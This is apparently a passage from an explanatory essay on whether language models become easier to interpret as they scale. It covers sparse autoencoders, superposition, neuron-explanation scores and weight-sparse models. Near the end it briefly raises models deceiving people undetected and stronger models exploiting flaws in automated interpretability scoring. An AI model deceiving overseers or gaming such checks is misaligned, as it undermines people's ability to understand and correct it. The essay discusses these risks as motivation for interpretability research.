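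None of this explains what happens inside a stage. To see how much work could remain, suppose a small model has reading, reasoning and output stages, each with 10,000 features. A larger model has the same stages, with equally sharp boundaries, but 100,000 features in each. Suppose also that a person needs five minutes to describe one feature.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Stages to find | 3 | 3 |
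| Features to describe | 30,000 | 300,000 |
| Hours needed to describe them | 2,500 | 25,000 |
| Possible links from one stage to the next | 200 million | 20 billion |

Finding the stages is no harder in the large model, but describing its features takes ten times as long, and there are a hundred times as many possible links between them. Clean boundaries save some work. If no feature in the reading stage acts directly on the output stage, researchers can ignore another 10 billion possible links in the large model, a third of the total. This saving is small compared with the hundredfold increase. The large model's reasoning stage alone has more than three times as many features as the whole small model.

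Better methods can reduce the computation needed for each link. In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate links statistically from recorded activations instead of running a separate intervention for each one. They tested this on models with up to 9 billion parameters. But when they link features in two layers, the computation still grows with the square of the number of features per layer.

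Nobody knows how fast the number of features grows in real models. *Asymmetric Scaling Laws from Sparse Features* (Sous and Winer, 2026) describes a theoretical model in which the number of different features in the training data grows more slowly than the data, because most features not yet seen are rare. If the feature ranked j by frequency appears in one of every j² examples, then D examples contain about √D different features, so a tenfold increase in features takes a hundredfold increase in data.

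Explaining a single answer would also take less work than the example suggests, because only a small share of a model's features are active on any one input and a researcher could ignore the rest. Showing that a model never performs some harmful computation is much harder, since that computation might involve features that are rarely active.

### Are the parts of larger models easier to read?

If Olah's curve is right, individual parts should become easier to read as models improve. The first large test on a language model, OpenAI's 2023 paper *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, found the opposite. In this test, GPT-4 reads texts that activate a neuron and writes a short explanation of what the neuron responds to. GPT-4 then uses only the explanation to predict the neuron's activations on other texts. The explanation's score is mainly the correlation between predicted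 and actual activations.

OpenAI applied this method to all 307,200 neurons of the largest GPT-2. Just over 1,000, about one in 300, had an explanation that scored 0.8 or more, and the vast majority scored poorly. The method did worse on larger models, perhaps because their later layers are harder to explain. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) summarizes the trend by saying that scores "plummet" as the explained model grows.

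However, the neuron may be the wrong unit to examine. OpenAI searched one layer's activations for directions that were easy to explain. These directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. Concepts could therefore become more distinct with scale even while neurons become harder to explain.

Probes limited to a few neurons each provide some evidence for this. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, reports that in a study by Gurnee and Tegmark, representations became sparser and more specific on average as models grew. This doesn't necessarily conflict with OpenAI's result. A neuron in a large model might respond to something more specific but harder to describe in a short phrase, such as one kind of clause in rental contracts.

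Later work has made the scores harder to trust. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined a common test in which an AI scorer reads an explanation and a text with some tokens marked, then judges whether the marked tokens fit the explanation. In stored results for 500 features of the smallest GPT-2, texts had an average of 3.6 marks when the feature was inactive and 1.9 when it was active. A rule that was given the number of marks on the inactive texts, but not the explanation, was right 96.9% of the time when both kinds of text were weighted equally. The AI scorers were right 83.8% of the time.

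OpenAI's neuron data has a similar problem, because its files list the five most activating texts first. On 400 neurons, Chen found that a rule using only this order scored 0.227, while GPT-4's predictions scored 0.160. The explanations still carry some information, since real ones scored 0.331 and shuffled ones 0.013 in a test without such cues. Chen didn't show that published rankings are wrong, so the decline with model size may be real. But the scores are a poor measure of how much of any model people understand.

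A high score doesn't show that a unit stands for one concept either. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) points out that a feature responding to five unrelated things can score well if its explanation lists all five.

### Sparse autoencoders

Since individual neurons are so often mixed, many researchers turned to sparse autoencoders. These are small networks that rewrite a layer's activations h as a combination of a few features from a much longer list:

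features = σ(W₁ × h + b₁)

reconstruction = W₂ × features + b₂

Here σ is a nonlinear function, and W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ are values that training adjusts. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises using many features at once, which should make each feature more likely to represent a single concept.

By 2024, researchers had scaled the method to GPT-4 and Claude, and *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) used AI to explain the features it found. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Anthropic's paper on Claude 3 Sonnet, larger autoencoders had lower losses, as scaling laws had predicted. This doesn't show whether larger language models are easier to decompose, because the comparison was between autoencoders of different sizes on the same language model. *Scaling Monosemanticity* also warns that loss is only a proxy for interpretable features.

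Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) show in *Sparse Transformer* that a sparse autoencoder can reconstruct an MLP's output accurately without accurately recovering the vectors that make it up. They trained a five-layer model on children's stories and let only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer be active at a time. Each neuron adds its own vector to the residual stream, so the correct decomposition of an MLP's output is known. A sparse autoencoder with the right number of features reconstructed the output with an error of 3.8%. But when they matched each true vector with the most similar learned feature, the average cosine similarity was 0.465. A transcoder, which learns to predict the MLP's output from its input, reached 0.709.

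Finding compact circuits may not require autoencoders. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons give descriptions as sparse as autoencoder features do. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model made its verbs agree with their subjects. In a task of going from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, small sets of neurons carried the intermediate steps, and changing them changed the answer. So a researcher can sometimes read a circuit in terms of neurons, even if most neurons in a model are hard to explain individually.

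### Does a wider model stop sharing neurons?

A wider model could use its extra dimensions to give each feature a place of its own. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, argue that large models do something else. They trained a toy model to compress n features into m dimensions and then recover them, where n is much larger than m. Its behaviour depended on how strong the superposition was:

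- **Weak superposition:** the model represents the most frequent features cleanly and ignores the rest. Its error comes from the features it left out, and falls steadily with width only if feature frequencies follow a particular pattern.
- **Strong superposition:** the model represents all the features, but their directions overlap. Its error comes mostly from the overlap and is roughly proportional to 1/m for a wide range of frequency patterns.

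The error falls as 1/m because it grows with the square of the overlap (cosine similarity) between directions, and when there are many more directions than dimensions, even the best arrangement leaves overlaps of about √(1/m). The capacity argument relies on this same fall in noise with width.

Liu, Liu and Gore then examined the output matrices of four model families (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia) with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. Treating each token as a feature, they found that the average squared overlap was roughly 1/m. They also fitted the part of the models' loss that depends on size and found that it is inversely proportional to width to the power 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted exponent of 1.

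If this is right, large models work better partly because they have less interference, even though their abilities still share components. This would explain how property (b), little interference between stages, could improve with width while property (c), separate components for separate abilities, stays about the same. The modest differences in neuron overlap between models with 24 and 123 billion parameters are consistent with this explanation.

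The evidence is indirect, though. Random directions also have an average squared overlap of 1/m, so that measurement mainly shows that the tokens' directions are well spread out. As *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes, the results concern the output matrix and don't identify what drives the loss in the rest of the network. The toy model has no transformer layers. According to Liu, Liu and Gore, developers scaling models from about 70 billion to 700 billion parameters have mostly added depth, which the theory doesn't cover.

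Korznikov and colleagues tested the effect of extra neurons more directly. They had an AI model describe 100 neurons and then use each description to pick out the texts that activate the neuron, where guessing would score 0.5:

| Model | Neurons per layer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, narrow | 256 | 0.565 |
| Ordinary, with the same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | 0.605 |
| Ordinary, wide | 8,192 | 0.667 |
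| Sparse, 8 neurons active at a time | 8,192 | 0.866 |

Making the MLP 32 times wider raised the score by 0.10, and limiting how many neurons could be active raised it by another 0.20. Automated scores have the weaknesses described above, but the same test was used for all four models. So extra width helped a little by itself and much more when training forced the model to use its neurons for separate things.

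In a further experiment, the researchers trained an ordinary MLP to reproduce the sparse one. Each neuron in the ordinary MLP mixed the roles of about 150 sparse neurons. The same computation can therefore be easy or hard to interpret depending on how a network stores it.

Developers may have little reason to prefer models that are easier to interpret. Liu, Liu and Gore found that stronger superposition gave a lower loss at the same width in their toy model. They suggest encouraging superposition so that smaller models can match larger ones. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey, describes one study in which performance improved as neurons became less specialised, but another in which more specialised neurons were associated with greater capacity.

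### Building the division in

Some developers try to make models readable from the start. The most direct claim that this gets easier with scale comes from Guide Labs, a company whose researchers Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe an 8-billion-parameter model called Steerling-8B. They inserted an extra module just before the model's output step. It expresses the final state as a sum of concepts, so the score for each possible token splits exactly into three parts:

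token score = known concepts + unknown concepts + remainder

The known concepts come from a list of more than 33,000 that the company extracted from millions of documents and used to label the training data. The model develops about three times as many unknown concepts by itself.

The researchers trained smaller versions over a thousandfold range of compute. Four measures of interpretability improved with compute, both in ordinary models that predict the next token and in diffusion models, which learn by filling in masked tokens. They then used the small diffusion models to predict the results for Steerling-8B, once from compute alone and once from the numbers of parameters and training tokens:

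| Measure | Better if | Predicted from compute | Predicted from parameters and tokens | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in detecting known concepts | lower | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Dependence between known and unknown concepts | lower | 2.157 | 0.624 | 1.550 |
| Share of token scores that comes from concepts | higher | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
| Match between concepts and their most likely tokens (1 to 5) | higher | 3.870 | 3.967 | 3.770 |

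Madsen and colleagues conclude that interpretability grows along with capability. But the model is trained to improve their measures. The first two are losses that training directly minimises, and another training loss raises the third by shrinking the remainder, so a model with more capacity should do better on them. The third measure also counts unknown concepts, so a share of 0.876 doesn't mean people can name 88% of the reasons for a prediction.

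For the fourth measure, an AI judge rates how well the tokens a concept promotes match the concept's label. This is the most independent measure, because no loss directly rewards it. But it improved mainly with the amount of training data, and in the ordinary models the number of parameters made almost no difference, so it gives little support to the idea that size makes concepts clearer.

The second measure, the dependence between known and unknown concepts, shows that results from small models can also be misleading. Steerling-8B did better than the forecast based on compute, but its dependence was about two and a half times the forecast based on parameters and tokens, even though that formula had fitted the small models better. The dependence rose sharply in the last third of the main training run, which hadn't happened in smaller trials. The company trained the model on a further 150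 billion tokens with a changed recipe, partly to correct this rise.

The module makes up about 4% of the model's parameters, and Steerling-8B's average benchmark score is within about 10% of the scores of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. The method requires concept labels for more than a trillion tokens of text. It also makes only the last step readable, because the transformer layers below the module, which determine which concepts are active, are about as hard to interpret as those in any other model.

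In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained models on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. On 20 simple tasks, the smallest circuits that could perform each task were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same loss.

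Part of this reduction follows from the method, because Gao and colleagues measured a circuit's size by counting its connections, and a sparse model has few of them. A better test is whether understanding a circuit lets people predict something new. One circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over the preceding text, so the researchers predicted that a very long nested list would dilute the signal and make the model close only one bracket. The model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

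*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many single nonzero weights in these models can be explained on their own, unlike those in ordinary models.

Scale also helps with sparse models, in which most weights are zero. Widening them without adding layers improved the trade-off between capability and simple circuits. With the number of nonzero weights held fixed, larger models were both more capable and easier to interpret. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of equal ability, and Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They consider it infeasible to build a frontier model this way.

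Korznikov and colleagues found a better trade-off by limiting active neurons instead of weights. Reducing the active neurons from 64 to 8 required an MLP only about 2.3 times wider to keep the same loss. It is unknown whether this holds beyond a five-layer model trained on children's stories.

### The case for optimism and the case against

As Hubinger reported it, Olah was optimistic about interpretability even if the explanation of a model turned out to be very long. He compared interpretability to turning a compiled program back into readable code. The result might be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of a large operating system, but it would be faithful to the model and people could understand it with enough effort. On this view, understanding the 300,000 features in the invented model would take a lot of work but be possible in principle.

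AI could do much of that work. OpenAI found that explanations improved as the model writing them became more capable, and expected future models to write better ones. This helps only if people can reliably check the explanations, since a stronger model could also get better at exploiting flaws in the scoring. Chen recommends reporting every score beside the best score that a rule could get without using the explanation.

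Gao and colleagues hope that sparse and ordinary models of all sizes share recurring circuit patterns. If they do, researchers could build readable models up to the level of GPT-3 and use them to learn what to look for in frontier models. Alternatively, they could train a sparse counterpart of a frontier model on one narrow but important kind of behaviour, such as deception.

They also state the pessimistic view that more capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description", which would limit any attempt to understand them completely. Sharp boundaries between stages would not help, because a stage could be easy to find and still have no description much simpler than its weights.

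In a review of the field, Barez and colleagues warn of an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it. They think this gap may widen with scale, so that models reason in ways nobody can trace and deception goes unnoticed. They also distinguish ambitious interpretability, which aims to explain a model's mechanisms completely, from pragmatic interpretability, which aims at specific safety tasks. Clean stages would be more useful for the pragmatic kind, because a probe at a stage boundary can be valuable if it reliably detects one dangerous behaviour, even if most of the model remains unexplained.
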